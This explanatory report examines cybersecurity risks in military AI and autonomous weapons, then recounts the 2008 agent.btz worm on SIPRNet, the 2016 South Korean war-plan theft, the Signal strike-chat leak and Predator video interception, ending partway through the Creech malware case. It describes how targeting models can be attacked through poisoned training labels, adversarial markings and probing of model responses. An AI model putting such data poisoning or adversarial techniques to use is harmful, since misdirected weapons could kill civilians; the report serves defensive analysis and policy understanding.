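# Cybersecurity of Military AI Systems and the Networks That Feed Autonomous Weapons

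## How an autonomous weapon depends on networks, and how intruders get in

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by a person. The US Department of Defense adopted a nearly identical definition in 2012 and kept it when it revised its policy in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that governments have not agreed on an international definition. The US definition depends on what the operator still has to do, however advanced the machine is. It covers armed drones that search an area for their own targets and shipboard guns that fire at incoming missiles while a sailor watches. Writers also distinguish a human "in the loop", who must approve each attack, from a human "on the loop", who supervises and can step in. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches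 the first to the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" weapons and the second to its operator-supervised ones.

An autonomous weapon rarely works alone. Sensors find its targets, software sorts them, commanders set limits, and technicians load its maps and programs. The command network consists of the computers and links that carry data, decisions and orders between sensors, commanders and weapons. An intruder in that network may be able to learn what the weapon will do, misdirect it or keep it on the ground without touching it.

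Most armed drones today still need a person at the controls. Nobody has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They consider Russia's V2U the closest, but later in the paper they describe Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems, so the boundary is evidently hard to draw. The trend toward autonomy is clearer. The Pentagon plans to put its scattered drone programmes under a single Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

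### What feeds the weapon

The network begins with sensors, such as radars, cameras, satellites, microphones and receivers that pick up enemy radio. Delta, the software Ukraine's forces use to coordinate their drones, takes in drone video, commercial satellite data, acoustic sensor data and reports that civilians send through a chatbot, according to CSIS. Security engineers use the term attack surface for all the points where an intruder could enter a system or influence it. The chatbot is part of Delta's attack surface because someone could influence Delta by sending a false sighting, without breaking into anything.

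Radio, satellite and cable links carry the data that sensors collect. Much of it ends up in cloud storage, in large shared data centres that a military owns or rents from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Administrators configure and manage everything on a cloud platform through a layer called the control plane. An intruder who reaches it may gain much the same powers as the administrators.

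The next component is the AI model, a program that gets its behaviour from training examples instead of rules written by a programmer. One model may sort images in the data centre while another runs on the drone. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists command, intelligence, logistics, training and drone autonomy among the military uses of AI. A command network may therefore depend on models at several points, most of them far from any weapon.

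Command software shows commanders a map, assigns tasks and keeps track of whose drone is where. Bondar and Mande argue that once this software picks targets by itself, it meets the US definition of an autonomous weapon, and that the Pentagon should regulate it as one. Whether or not they are right about the law, their argument has some force for security, because an intruder in the command software can misdirect all the drones that take orders from it, while an intruder in a single drone can usually misuse only that drone.

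The weapon also depends on two less visible parts, its mission file and its maintenance and update channels. The mission file holds the route, maps, target description and forbidden areas for one flight. The channels include technicians' laptops, test equipment at depots and the suppliers' servers that deliver new software. The weapon relies, too, on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as weapon mounts, or the pumps and turbines that supply a drone base with the fuel and electricity it needs to launch aircraft.

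### One target report, from radar to drone

In a hypothetical case, an airborne radar picks up three vehicles driving north along a road at 40 kilometres an hour. The radar's computer turns the echoes into a short report of time, position, speed and heading. A data link carries the report to a military cloud, where software merges it with a recent satellite photograph of the road. An AI model labels the middle vehicle a mobile missile launcher, with a confidence score of 0.87, and a symbol appears on an officer's map.

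The officer authorises an attack within limits. The drone may search a square five kilometres on each side, centred on the point where the launcher should be by then, and it has 20 minutes. Planning software writes these limits into a mission file, and a crew loads the file onto the drone. The drone flies to the square, searches it with its own camera and model, and attacks the first vehicle that matches. Nobody approves that last step, which makes this drone an autonomous weapon.

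An intruder can try to read the report, alter it or block it. Security engineers have three aims, one to counter each threat. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data, integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys it, and availability means that those who need it can get it in time. The US standards agency, NIST, based its 2004 rulebook, *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, on the same three aims. They apply to the invented report as follows:

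| Step | What reading gives an intruder | What altering gives | What blocking gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Where the radar is looking, and where it is not | False vehicles, or missing ones, from the start | A blind spot over the road |
| Data link | Positions of units and the pace of their work | A wrong time or place on a genuine report | An out-of-date map |
| Cloud storage | Many sensors' data in one place | False records that other programs treat as genuine | The loss of several functions at once |
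| AI model | Knowledge of what the model fails to recognise | A launcher labelled as a lorry, or a bus as a launcher | A return to slower sorting by hand |
| Command software | The commander's intentions | A friendly unit marked as hostile, or a task for the wrong drone | Orders by voice, or no orders |
| Mission file | Route, time and target, enough for an ambush | A shifted search area or a missing forbidden zone | A drone that stays on the ground |
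| Maintenance and updates | Software versions and their known faults | Hostile code in every drone that takes the update | Known faults that stay open |

A small change to the data can misdirect the drone. Suppose the intruder makes the radar report look ten minutes more recent than it is. At 40 kilometres an hour, the launcher travels about 6.7 kilometres in ten minutes, but the search square extends only 2.5 kilometres north of its centre. The launcher is therefore well outside the square when the drone arrives, and the drone searches among whatever other vehicles are there, even though it is working correctly and nobody has breached its own security. A second sensor on the same road might expose the error if a person or program compares the two reports.

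The three kinds of harm also overlap. In her 2023 report *AI and International Security*, UNIDIR researcher Ioana Puscas describes two hypothetical attacks on a combat drone's target recognition. In one, a third party changes which objects the training data label as "enemy". The drone mistakes civilian buses for military vehicles, and its remote operators, pressed for time and reassured by a high confidence score, approve the strike. In the other, somebody paints military insignia on buses to make the drone misidentify them, but the operators notice and switch off the recognition software. The drone can then no longer recognize targets, so an attack on integrity ends as a loss of availability.

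Reading a system's data often helps an intruder alter the system later. Puscas explains that an adversary who watches how a model responds to many different inputs learns about its internal structure and can use that knowledge to manipulate it. Saltini (2024), in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, gives the example of altered drone imagery that hides a mobile missile launcher. She also describes attacks that block the AI managing supplies, which could leave troops short at a critical moment.

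For a weapon that attacks without further approval, altered data is probably the gravest of the three, because a blocked report usually stops a strike while an altered one can redirect it. Loss of availability can be worse in other cases. For example, a ship may be sunk if it loses its radar picture as missiles approach.

### Four ways in

The first of a few routes into these systems is a supply-chain attack, in which the intruder enters through a supplier's software, hardware, service or staff instead of the target's own defences. Militaries are exposed to this because private companies develop most of the AI they use. Kerstin Vignard wrote for UNIDIR in 2017 that a military that adopts civilian components often has to add military-grade security afterwards, and that any component may contain a deliberate backdoor or an honest mistake (Vignard, in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous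 Technologies*). An attacker doesn't need to go near the drone. Puscas mentions breaking into the company that develops it, or altering the public data that software companies use to build their models.

The second route is a stolen credential, which is a password, key, card or token that proves to a system who a user or machine is. An intruder with a valid credential looks like a legitimate user, so defences meant to keep strangers out have little basis for blocking them. The intruder gains the owner's access rights, which may cover a single folder for a clerk or the whole control plane for an administrator.

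Human error, the third, includes ordinary mistakes such as leaving a server open to the internet, putting a secret document on the wrong network, plugging a found USB stick into a work computer, or replying to a forged email. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons listed human error, coding errors, enemy cyber attacks and infiltration of industry among the causes of weapon failure, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time.

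The fourth route is unpatched software, which has a flaw its owner has not yet repaired. Sometimes the owner cannot repair it because no defender knows it exists; attackers' tools for such flaws are called zero-day exploits. In figures Vignard cites from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the "Heartbleed" bug sat in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before anyone discovered it, and analysts put the average time before such flaws are discovered and repaired at ten months. Even a known flaw can stay unrepaired. In the 2026 breach of Cloud One, the US Air Force's cloud platform, intruders used a software flaw to reach the control plane, and staff afterwards could not apply fixes to the platform's applications, according to anonymous sources in The Straits Times' *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026).

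Intruders tend to combine routes. For example, they might get a supplier's password from a careless reply to an email, use it to log in to a server, and then exploit an old flaw on that server to get further into the network.

### The usual defences

Militaries separate their networks by level of secrecy. The US military keeps unclassified work on one network, uses SIPRNet for information classified up to Secret, and has other networks for more highly classified information. This separation limits who can reach the data, but a classified network may still have a great many users, any of whom can make a mistake or lose a credential.

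An air gap separates a network from the internet and from less trusted networks, which stops an intruder who relies on a live connection. Data still has to get in and out, since a targeting system needs fresh maps, so staff copy files to a USB drive or similar device and carry them across, as TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* describes. These devices can also carry hostile code across the gap.

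Encryption scrambles data so that only the holder of the right key can read it, and a digital signature lets the recipient detect any change to the data. Together they protect the confidentiality and integrity of data sent over a link. They do not prevent jamming, and they do not protect against a false report that entered at the radar, because the system will encrypt and sign that report like any other.

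Older networks often trusted anyone who had got past the outer defenses. A zero-trust design checks every user, device and request each time, even inside the network. This limits what an intruder can reach with a stolen password and makes the intruder more likely to trip an alarm. The drawback is that it requires many checks, some of which must work over poor radio links in the field.

A red team is a group of testers who attack a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. An authority to operate is a US official's formal decision that a system's security risk is acceptable for use. The decision applies to one version of the software at one date, and later updates can make it obsolete.

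The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems*, the 2023 version of its directive, requires weapons to have cybersecurity and anti-tamper mechanisms in proportion to what could happen if an unauthorised party interfered. It leaves the people who apply it with the hard question of how much protection is enough for a given weapon.

### What autonomy changes

Much of this applies equally to a modern fighter jet or warship. Vignard therefore separates the weaknesses that autonomous weapons share with other weapons from those that are unique to them or especially severe in them. The shared weaknesses include software flaws, jammable links, insecure suppliers, and the presence of any flaw in every weapon of the same class. The second group includes the difficulty of checking a weapon that is out of contact, long deployments, the opacity, speed and unpredictability of AI models, and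 corrupted data. Corrupted data includes data poisoning, which is planting false or crafted examples in training data so that the trained model misbehaves, and adversarial inputs, which are objects, images or signals crafted to make a model misread what it senses.

Vignard's distinction is less sharp than it looks. A cruise missile also flies out of contact, and a targeting model is just as opaque when a human approves each of its suggestions. She also extends her analysis to what she calls "autonomy at rest", the decision aids that never leave a headquarters. In nearly every item, the difference autonomy makes seems to be that bad data takes effect sooner and people find out about it later.

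Three to six people now take part in a strike by one small attack drone in Ukraine, according to CSIS. They fly the drone, watch the sensor feeds, prepare the payload and decide whether to strike. Militaries want autonomy partly to free most of these people for other work, but that also removes people who might point out that the truck on the screen looks like a school bus. Distance weakens this check too. Puscas notes that operators far from the weapon may take significantly longer to understand that something has gone wrong. Having people present is not always enough, however. In her hypothetical strike on the buses, people looked at the result and approved it. A person in the loop helps only if they have enough time and some independent information to doubt the machine.

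Operators who get used to a weapon making strange but brilliant choices will no longer take odd behaviour as a sign that someone has tampered with it. Vignard recalls a move that the Go-playing program AlphaGo made against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts called "non-human" and which turned out to be brilliant.

If all the drones in a fleet run the same code, Puscas warns, an attacker who can seize one can perhaps seize them all. According to Vignard, using different software in different weapons would contain the damage, but it would also make the weapons harder to connect, and weapons from different suppliers might interact in ways that no one planned. Uniform software also has an advantage, since the update channel that could spread hostile code to a whole fleet also spreads the repair. That makes the channel one of the most valuable targets in the network. An attacker may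 not need many successes. Vignard expects that if a single autonomous weapon turned on civilians or its own side, commanders might ground the entire class while investigators worked out whether the cause was a malfunction, a mistake or an attack.

The last change is speed. If the model in the invented case flagged 600 vehicles an hour and an analyst needed 30 seconds to check each one, five analysts would have to work nonstop to keep up. Vignard's examples come from commerce, and she cites no military case. Two booksellers' pricing programs once reacted to each other on an online marketplace until a biology textbook that normally sold for less than $40 was priced at more than $23 million. Stock markets have had similar "flash crashes". By analogy, she fears a "flash conflict" between military systems, and suggests that an attacker might set one off on purpose. The damage from such a conflict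 would be harder to undo than a wrong price, which a bookseller can correct afterwards.

### Would a weapon without a data link be safer?

One response to these risks is to build weapons that need no link to an operator after launch. CSIS calls that link the critical weakness of today's drones, because most of them crash or drift off course when it is cut. A weapon that doesn't need the link avoids this failure, and nobody can jam its orders or send it false ones by radio. Vignard notes that some people see jamming as a reason to want more autonomy, because they think it would make an arsenal more resilient.

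The argument is right about the radio link in flight, but removing that link from the invented drone at launch leaves the other openings in the table. The false time on the radar report has already had its effect. The mission file, the model and the last software update are all aboard, along with anything an intruder put in them, and Vignard points out that hostile code can lie dormant in a weapon until something triggers it. The enemy can still paint and disguise what the drone's camera sees. If the drone uses satellite navigation, its receiver is also open to false signals.

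If an analyst spots the false time five minutes after launch, an officer can call the drone back only if there is still a communications link. The Department of Defense addressed a version of this problem in its 2012 directive, which barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from picking new targets by themselves after losing contact. For those weapons, a broken link means a missed target at worst, whereas a fully autonomous weapon continues its mission.

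How much this matters depends mainly on how long the weapon is deployed. For a 20-minute flight with a carefully checked mission file, doing without the link may well be safer, especially where jamming is heavy. But if a weapon waits at sea for months, enemies have months to study it, and its owners may learn of a software flaw they cannot repair. Vignard asks whether they could at least recall such a weapon or trigger a safe shutdown. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon that cannot complete its attack within the limits its commander intended must either break off or request operator input before continuing. A weapon with no link can only break off, and it will do so only if the limits in its mission file are still the ones the commander set.

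## Malware and leaks across the air gap: the United States in 2008 and South Korea in 2016

Intruders have trouble reaching a machine that has no outside connection, which is why militaries isolate their secret networks and some engineers want drones without a data link. In 2008 a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, still got onto SIPRNet and an even more secret US network. In 2016 hackers stole war plans from a South Korean military network that should have had no connection to the internet.

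### The worm on SIPRNet

The official account of the 2008 infection is *Defending a New Domain* (Lynn, 2010), a Foreign Affairs article by William Lynn, then the US deputy secretary of defense. Nakashima's *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (2011), a longer account in the Washington Post, draws on interviews with two dozen current and former officials and others who knew of the operation.

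The worm had circulated on the internet for months before it turned up on the military computers of a NATO government in June 2008. Mikko Hypponen of the Finnish security company F-Secure named it agent.btz. Any USB stick used in an infected computer picked up a copy, which could then infect the next computer. Once installed, the worm looked for documents and sent out signals, called beacons, to get instructions from a master computer on which files to take and how to send them.

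In October 2008 a young analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, noticed beacons coming from SIPRNet. The worm had also infected JWICS, the network that carries top-secret intelligence. The agency's director was told on the afternoon of Friday, 24 October, and officials briefed the Pentagon's leaders and senior members of Congress that evening. The analysts worked through the night on a remedy. Since the worm was waiting for instructions, they could answer its beacons with an order to shut down. The next day they drove a server to a nearby military office to check that the shutdown order would not disrupt the software commanders use in battle, and the worm on the test server went dormant.

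The clean-up, Operation Buckshot Yankee, took much longer. Technicians had to take each infected computer offline, clean it and reformat its drive. According to Nakashima, new infections tailed off in early 2009, but *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) puts the whole effort at nearly 14 months. The work was slow partly because the military did not know what computers it had. General Kevin Chilton, whose Strategic Command oversaw network defence, asked how many computers were on the network and how they were configured, and could not get an answer in over a month. Lynn put the total in 2010 at seven million devices on 15,000 networks.

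Meanwhile, another NSA unit searched foreign networks for new variants of the worm so that defenders could prepare for them. The military's cyber-attack unit proposed disabling the worm on other people's computers, including some abroad. Senior officials refused because the worm looked to them like espionage rather than an attack.

In November the Pentagon banned USB sticks worldwide, and it did not relax the ban until February 2010. Troops resented it. Many officers in Iraq and Afghanistan wore sticks full of crucial information on lanyards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon computer networks attacked* (2008), and others used them to download combat imagery. People needed the sticks partly because of the air gap. Lynn later said the breach happened when someone used one to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one, as the Pentagon's news service reported in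 *Lynn: Cyberwarfare Extends Scope of Conflict* (2010).

The infection probably also hastened a merger of the military's cyber task forces, which Pentagon leaders had been considering before the worm appeared. In June 2009 Robert Gates, the defense secretary, ordered the task forces combined into a single US Cyber Command. It started work in May 2010 and reached full operation that October, with a staff of 750 and a budget of $155 million. According to Shachtman, the military also made security training and software patches mandatory, and sped up the introduction of a system for detecting threats on individual computers.

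### Who sent the worm, and did secrets get out?

Lynn wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on a flash drive, which someone then inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Investigators never established this. They collected thousands of drives, many infected, but gave up looking for the first one. Officials told Nakashima that one likely culprit was an American in Afghanistan, where infections were most numerous, who had used a drive at an internet café and then in a classified machine. That explanation is at least as consistent with a worm already spreading on the internet as with a deliberate plant. In a popular version, which Stilwell repeats in *The worst cyber attack in DoD history*, somebody finds the drive in a parking lot, but neither Lynn nor Nakashima mentions this.

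US officials suspected Russia's intelligence service almost from the start, and Russia called the allegation groundless. Some former officials saw signs of Russian work in the code but doubted spies had written it to get into the Pentagon. They thought it might have come from organised criminals or from someone who had adapted a Russian original. Others were sure the Pentagon was the target. The troops who spoke to Shachtman were reluctant to blame any government. Agent.btz was a variant of a three-year-old worm that the security company Symantec had rated "very low" risk. Administrators could have contained it by turning off the Windows feature that automatically runs programs on a newly inserted drive.

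When Shachtman pressed him, Lynn said that the worm "was tied to a foreign intelligence service", a weaker claim than the one in his article. He agreed that it was not a very capable threat, and said that this "kind of makes the point". He argued that if such a modest program could compromise the networks, the Pentagon needed a new strategy, which was surely right regardless of who wrote the worm.

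Lynn was also careful in describing the damage, writing that data "could be transferred" to servers under foreign control. Threatpost reported that it "was then transferred", which is a much stronger claim because a worm inside an isolated network still needs a way to send data out.

To steal a file over the network, the people behind agent.btz needed a beacon to reach their master computer, their instructions to get back to the infected machine, and the file to travel out. An ordinary office computer's internet connection can carry all three. SIPRNet and JWICS, according to Shachtman, had "only the thinnest of connections to the public internet", so the beacons may well have never reached the master computer, and the worm's owners may never have learned where it had spread. The isolation may also have helped the NSA catch the worm, since a computer on a secret network has little legitimate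 reason to contact an outside address.

In principle, someone could also have unknowingly carried stolen files on a USB stick from a classified machine to one with an internet connection. The worm had infected unclassified military computers too, where it did not need anyone to carry the files. Those computers also held useful information, because the military arranges the movement and resupply of its troops partly over unclassified networks linked to the internet.

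Officials told Nakashima that no evidence had emerged that the worm had reached a master computer or put secret documents in enemy hands. That does not prove that nothing leaked. The NSA could not at first tell how long the worm had been there, and an officer who took part in the clean-up told Shachtman it was "all unclear" how much the worm had grabbed and whether any of it got out. Still, it seems likely that few secrets, if any, left SIPRNet this way.

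### South Korea's missing gap

The South Korean military fared much worse, because its internal network was connected to the internet. *Government Loses Lawsuit Against Domestic Companies Over '2016 North Korea Defense Network Hacking'* (Choi, 2020) summarises the military prosecutors' reconstruction of the intrusion. The hackers first broke into the company that supplied the military's antivirus software, where they collected and studied the program's source code and its certificates, the digital credentials that mark software or a machine as genuine. Next they got into the defence ministry's antivirus relay server, which was on the internet side. About 20,000 military computers connected to that server, according to *South Korea Cyber Command Hacked via "Vaccine Routing Server"* (Arsene, 2016). The hackers then spread malware to servers and PCs on the internal network through the Defense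 Integrated Data Center, where information from the army, navy and air force comes together and where the two networks met.

It is not entirely clear who connected the two networks. Rhee Cheol-hee, a ruling-party member of the National Assembly's defence committee, blamed careless maintenance. "They should have removed the connector jack immediately after maintenance work," he said, according to Business Insider. The government sued the network's contractor and the antivirus company for 5 billion won, alleging that they had failed to keep the networks apart and had not reported the hack even after the police told them about it. The Seoul Central District Court rejected the claim in August 2020.

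The military was slow to grasp what had happened. In early October 2016 officials said that the hackers had affected no computers on the internal network and had probably stolen nothing. Security Affairs' *South Korea's military cyber command was hacked last month* (2016) reported their reasoning that the internal network had no direct connection to the hacked server. The network's designers had planned no such connection, but one existed. By December the ministry had to admit that confidential data had leaked, according to International Business Times' *South Korean defence ministry's cyber wing attacked by suspected North Korean hackers* (2016).

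The scale of the theft came out only in October 2017, when Rhee, citing the defence ministry, said the hackers had taken 235 gigabytes. The stolen files included Operational Plan 5015, the latest US–South Korean plan for all-out war, which reportedly has a section on killing the North Korean leadership. They also included Operational Plan 3100, for smaller provocations, contingency plans for special forces, and information on important military sites and power plants, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea stole classified data* (2017). A year after the theft, the ministry had identified only 53 gigabytes, or 10,700 documents, according to Gizmodo's *North Korea Reportedly Hacked US South Korean War Plans* (2017). It did not know what was in the other 182 gigabytes.

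Courthouse News dates the theft to August and September 2016. If the hackers had spread the transfer evenly over 30 days, they would have moved just under 8 gigabytes a day, which is easy to miss in a busy data centre unless someone is watching for it.

South Korea blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility and accused Seoul of fabricating the claim. The prosecutors cited internet addresses in the Chinese city of Shenyang that North Korean hackers had used before, and malware similar to what those hackers had used earlier. A skilled impostor could fake both, but North Korea had an obvious motive and the attribution is plausible.

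The damage is hard to measure. Planners can rewrite a war plan, and the United States has repeatedly revised its military options for North Korea since the theft, according to Business Insider. The stolen information about power plants will probably stay useful to an enemy for years, because the plants are hard to move.

### Strike times on a private phone

Authorised users can also carry secrets out of a closed network without any malware. Not long after Buckshot Yankee, somebody passed a huge number of documents from a classified US network to WikiLeaks, and the government charged an Army intelligence analyst. A more recent case involved the secretary of defense.

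On the evening of 14 March 2025, the head of US Central Command sent the Pentagon's leaders an email over SIPRNet with the plan for the next day's strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen. He marked it SECRET. At 11:44 the next morning, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used his personal phone to post details of the plan to a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The chat had 19 members, including the editor of The Atlantic, whom the national security adviser had added by mistake. Hegseth's message, sent two to four hours before the strikes, listed aircraft types, launch times and strike times, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025), the Pentagon's internal watchdog.

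The investigators traced the message to the first email partly through its errors. Central Command had adjusted the schedule about an hour before the strikes, but the chat still showed the earlier times. The message and the email also both contained the sentence "We are currently clean on OPSEC" (operational security).

Hegseth replied in writing that he had shared only general details, which he had the authority to declassify, and that nothing in them "would endanger our troops or the mission". The inspector general accepted that he had this authority. But Hegseth had broken a Pentagon instruction that bars staff from using personal devices for official business and from sending non-public information over unapproved apps. The inspector general also concluded that if the Houthis had obtained the message, they might have countered the attack or moved out of its way, and US pilots could have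 been harmed. None of this happened, but the inspector general is more convincing about the risk. Central Command officials said that they sometimes declassify details of an operation afterwards, but not usually before it ends, and launch times are most useful to an enemy while the aircraft are still on their way.

Signal encrypts its messages, and there is no sign that anyone broke the encryption. But it gave no protection against a member who should not have been there, and it would not protect against someone who takes over a member's account by phishing, which hackers have used on soldiers in Ukraine. The app also made the investigation harder, because some of the Signal messages were automatically deleted, whereas the SIPRNet emails survived with their exact times. Hegseth declined to be interviewed or to hand over his phone, so the investigators relied partly on the transcript in The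 Atlantic. *Hegseth had second Signal chat with details of Yemen strike* (Copp, 2025) described reports of another chat in which he had shared strike details with a group that included his wife and brother.

The habit goes well beyond one official. In a companion report, *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025), the inspector general reviewed seven earlier reports on the subject and found that 22 of their 48 recommendations were still open. One of the seven concerned US Air Force personnel in Romania who handled weapons shipments to Ukraine. They had sent official information over public networks from their own devices because their command had not given them suitable equipment or clear guidance on what was secret.

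Better official tools would presumably have helped in Romania, and the Pentagon's chief information officer has agreed to provide them and to train senior officials. They might not have helped in Hegseth's case, because he spent that day in a secure room with several approved ways to reach the other officials. The chief information officer's office refused to cover the dangers of unapproved apps in the annual cyber training, and the intelligence office offered only a smaller version of the department-wide survey that the inspector general wanted.

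### What an air gap is worth

The two network breaches are fairly good evidence that air gaps help. Agent.btz spread for months across a mostly intact gap, but investigators found no evidence that it delivered any secrets. In South Korea, where a connector bridged the gap, hackers took 235 gigabytes. The comparison is not entirely fair, because those hackers had prepared carefully and agent.btz may have reached SIPRNet by accident. A capable agency that set out to steal data from SIPRNet would probably have planned a way to get it out. But it would have needed someone with a USB stick or a cable left connected by mistake, and arranging either takes time and risks discovery.

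The lack of a return path mainly protects confidentiality. It would not stop a worm that deletes maps or shifts the coordinates in a mission file, because such a worm does not have to send data back to its operators. If agent.btz had carried such instructions from the start, the same USB sticks would have delivered them to SIPRNet.

An air gap can also make its owners complacent. Lynn said that before 2008, "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated". He concluded that a "fortress mentality" would not work and that defenders must also hunt for intruders inside their own networks. Militaries have since adopted zero-trust designs based on a similar view. In South Korea, trust in the air gap did more direct harm, because it led officials to rule out a theft that had already happened.

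The air gap explains only part of the neglect. Chilton's staff might have struggled to count seven million devices however they were connected. In 2006, two years before the worm, the NSA had set up the team that later found it. The team's job was to hunt for suspicious activity on secret networks, so someone had evidently already doubted that the gap would keep intruders out. The failure lay more in the routine work of keeping inventories, installing patches and switching off risky features.

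Isolation makes patching harder. A computer on the internet can fetch a patch within hours, but someone has to bring each patch to an isolated network and check it first. Known flaws stay open if staff do this rarely, and automating it makes the server that distributes the updates a target, as happened with the South Korean antivirus server. Hardware that physically lets data flow in only one direction could partly solve this by admitting updates while letting nothing out. It might have prevented the South Korean theft if it had been the only link between the two networks. It would still admit a malicious update, so someone has to test each one on a separate machine before it reaches the computers that prepare a weapon's mission.

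## Intercepted drone video and an infected drone control station, 2009 to 2011

A remotely flown drone cannot be air-gapped, because its crew controls it by radio and anyone in range can receive the signal. Within three years, US forces found their drones' video on militants' laptops in Iraq, discovered malware in a drone control station in Nevada, and lost a stealth drone that Iran then showed on television.

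### How a crew flies a drone from a distance

The Predator began as a surveillance drone in the 1990s and later carried missiles. A pilot on the ground flew it with a joystick, and a second operator aimed its cameras. The aircraft received their commands and sent back video and instrument readings.

Two main links carried this traffic, according to Air Combat Command's *Communication Integration and Interoperability*, a chapter of a 1996 Air Force operating plan. Within about 185 kilometres, the drone and its control station exchanged signals directly over a line-of-sight link. Farther out, the signals went through a commercial satellite. The satellite link had a longer delay, so crews used the line-of-sight link for takeoff and landing.

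Both links broadcast the video over a wide area. In *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin of Columbia University calculated that a drone flying at 1,500 metres over flat ground is in line of sight of everyone within nearly 140 kilometres. The satellite beam covered an area about 2,800 kilometres across. Someone who intercepts the video learns where the drone is looking, but to steer the drone they would have to send commands that it accepts, which is much harder.

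### Predator video on militants' laptops

In December 2008, US troops in Iraq found recorded Predator video on the laptop of a captured Shiite militant. In July 2009, they found far more on other laptops, and signs that several groups were sharing it. *Insurgents Hack U.S. Drones* (Gorman, Dreazen and Cole, 2009) first reported the interceptions in the Wall Street Journal. The militants had used programs such as SkyGrabber, a $25.95 Russian product for capturing music, films and other files downloaded from the internet. Because the video was unencrypted, they did not have to steal a key or break into a computer. US officials saw no evidence that the militants had controlled a drone or interfered with its flight.

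Press accounts disagreed on which link the militants had tapped. Wired's defence blog described line-of-sight signals, while CBS News' *U.S. was Warned of Predator Drone Hacking* described someone using SkyGrabber with a satellite dish and modem. The use of SkyGrabber makes the satellite link more likely, but the line-of-sight link may also have been open to interception.

The Pentagon had known of the weakness since the Bosnian war of the 1990s but assumed that local enemies would not know how to exploit it. Several signs suggested otherwise. In November 2001 John Locker, a British satellite enthusiast, came across live video from US spy planes over the Balkans being broadcast on a commercial television satellite. The pictures included the exact coordinates of what the camera was filming. Locker made dozens of calls to military offices, and one officer wrote back that the problem was a "known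 hardware limitation". The broadcasts were still running five months later, according to the Center for Public Integrity, which noted that the Polish television channels on the same satellite were encrypted.

Iraq may also have watched US drone video before the 2003 invasion. A minister under Saddam Hussein told US investigators that he had seen live overhead video during that period, supposedly of US bases in the region. The investigators' report, which the CIA published in 2005, suggested that a relative of Saddam's had probably downloaded it from US drones. So three years before the first laptop was found, the Pentagon already had good reason to doubt its assumption.

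### Why the video had no encryption

The Predator's age is part of the explanation. Bellovin thought that video encryption equipment might have added significantly to the aircraft's weight and cost in 1995, when the United States saw no major enemy. The drone also used its maker's own communications technology, which did not work easily with standard encryption. The Air Force had hoped to replace the Predator with DarkStar, a stealthier drone that could encrypt its signals, but the Pentagon cancelled DarkStar in 1999.

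Encryption also requires distributing keys to everyone who needs the video, including soldiers in the field and allied troops, and an enemy who captures one receiver may get the key with it. Schneier argued in *Intercepting Predator Video* that distributing keys was harder than the encryption itself. Some officials feared that it would slow the sharing of urgent video. For Bellovin, the choice depended on whether more lives would be lost because troops mishandled their keys or because the enemy was watching. He added that the answer changes as interception gets easier.

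The Air Force may also have thought the video contained little that needed protection. Its 1996 plan described the Predator video it broadcast to other users as unclassified. By 2002, according to the Center for Public Integrity, Pentagon guidelines classified live drone imagery as Secret, but the equipment did not yet comply.

These are fair reasons for the original design but weaker ones for leaving it unchanged for another decade, especially since some officers had seen a worse danger. In 2004 and 2005, members of the Joint Staff, which serves the country's top military officers, discussed whether Russia or China might alter the video and feed it back to US commanders. One officer imagined a commander who sees an empty landscape on the screen just before enemy tanks reach the command post. Such an attack would compromise the video's integrity, while the militants in Iraq breached only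 its confidentiality. More senior officers were preoccupied with roadside bombs and largely dismissed the concern, according to Fox News' *Officers Warned of Flaw in U.S. Drones in 2004*.

The Air Force was slow to encrypt its drones' video. In December 2009 a defence official assured reporters that the interception was "an old issue that's been addressed", according to *Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones* (2009), but this was at best true of part of the fleet. Route Fifty's *Encryption of Predator video feeds will take time* (2009) pointed out that the Air Force, in a plan published that July, did not expect to finish encrypting the fleet until 2014. Technicians had to upgrade the aircraft and much of the network between them and their operators. Shachtman and Axe (2012), in *Most U.S. Drones Openly Broadcast Secret Video Feeds*, found that more than half of the Predators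 and their larger successors, the Reapers, still sent unencrypted video.

Officials also said that the interceptions had harmed no troops and compromised no missions. That may be true, but it is hard to check, because a US crew that finds an empty house can't easily tell whether a militant left after seeing his house on the intercepted video.

Iran made a larger claim in February 2019, when a Revolutionary Guards commander said that his forces had brought seven or eight US drones over Syria and Iraq "under our control" and monitored their intelligence. According to Bellingcat's *Has Iran Been Hacking U.S. Drones?* (2019), Iran's Fars News published footage that appeared to show a surveillance flight, a crash landing and an airstrike destroying a drone. If genuine, the footage suggests that Iran obtained video, but it does not show that Iran steered a drone.

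### The malware at Creech

In 2011, most US drone pilots worked at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Each room they worked in had a rack of servers and a ground control station, the drone's "cockpit". The stations were not meant to connect to the public internet, so crews used removable hard drives to load map updates and carry mission videos between computers. The military had restricted such drives after the agent.btz infection, but Creech had an exemption.

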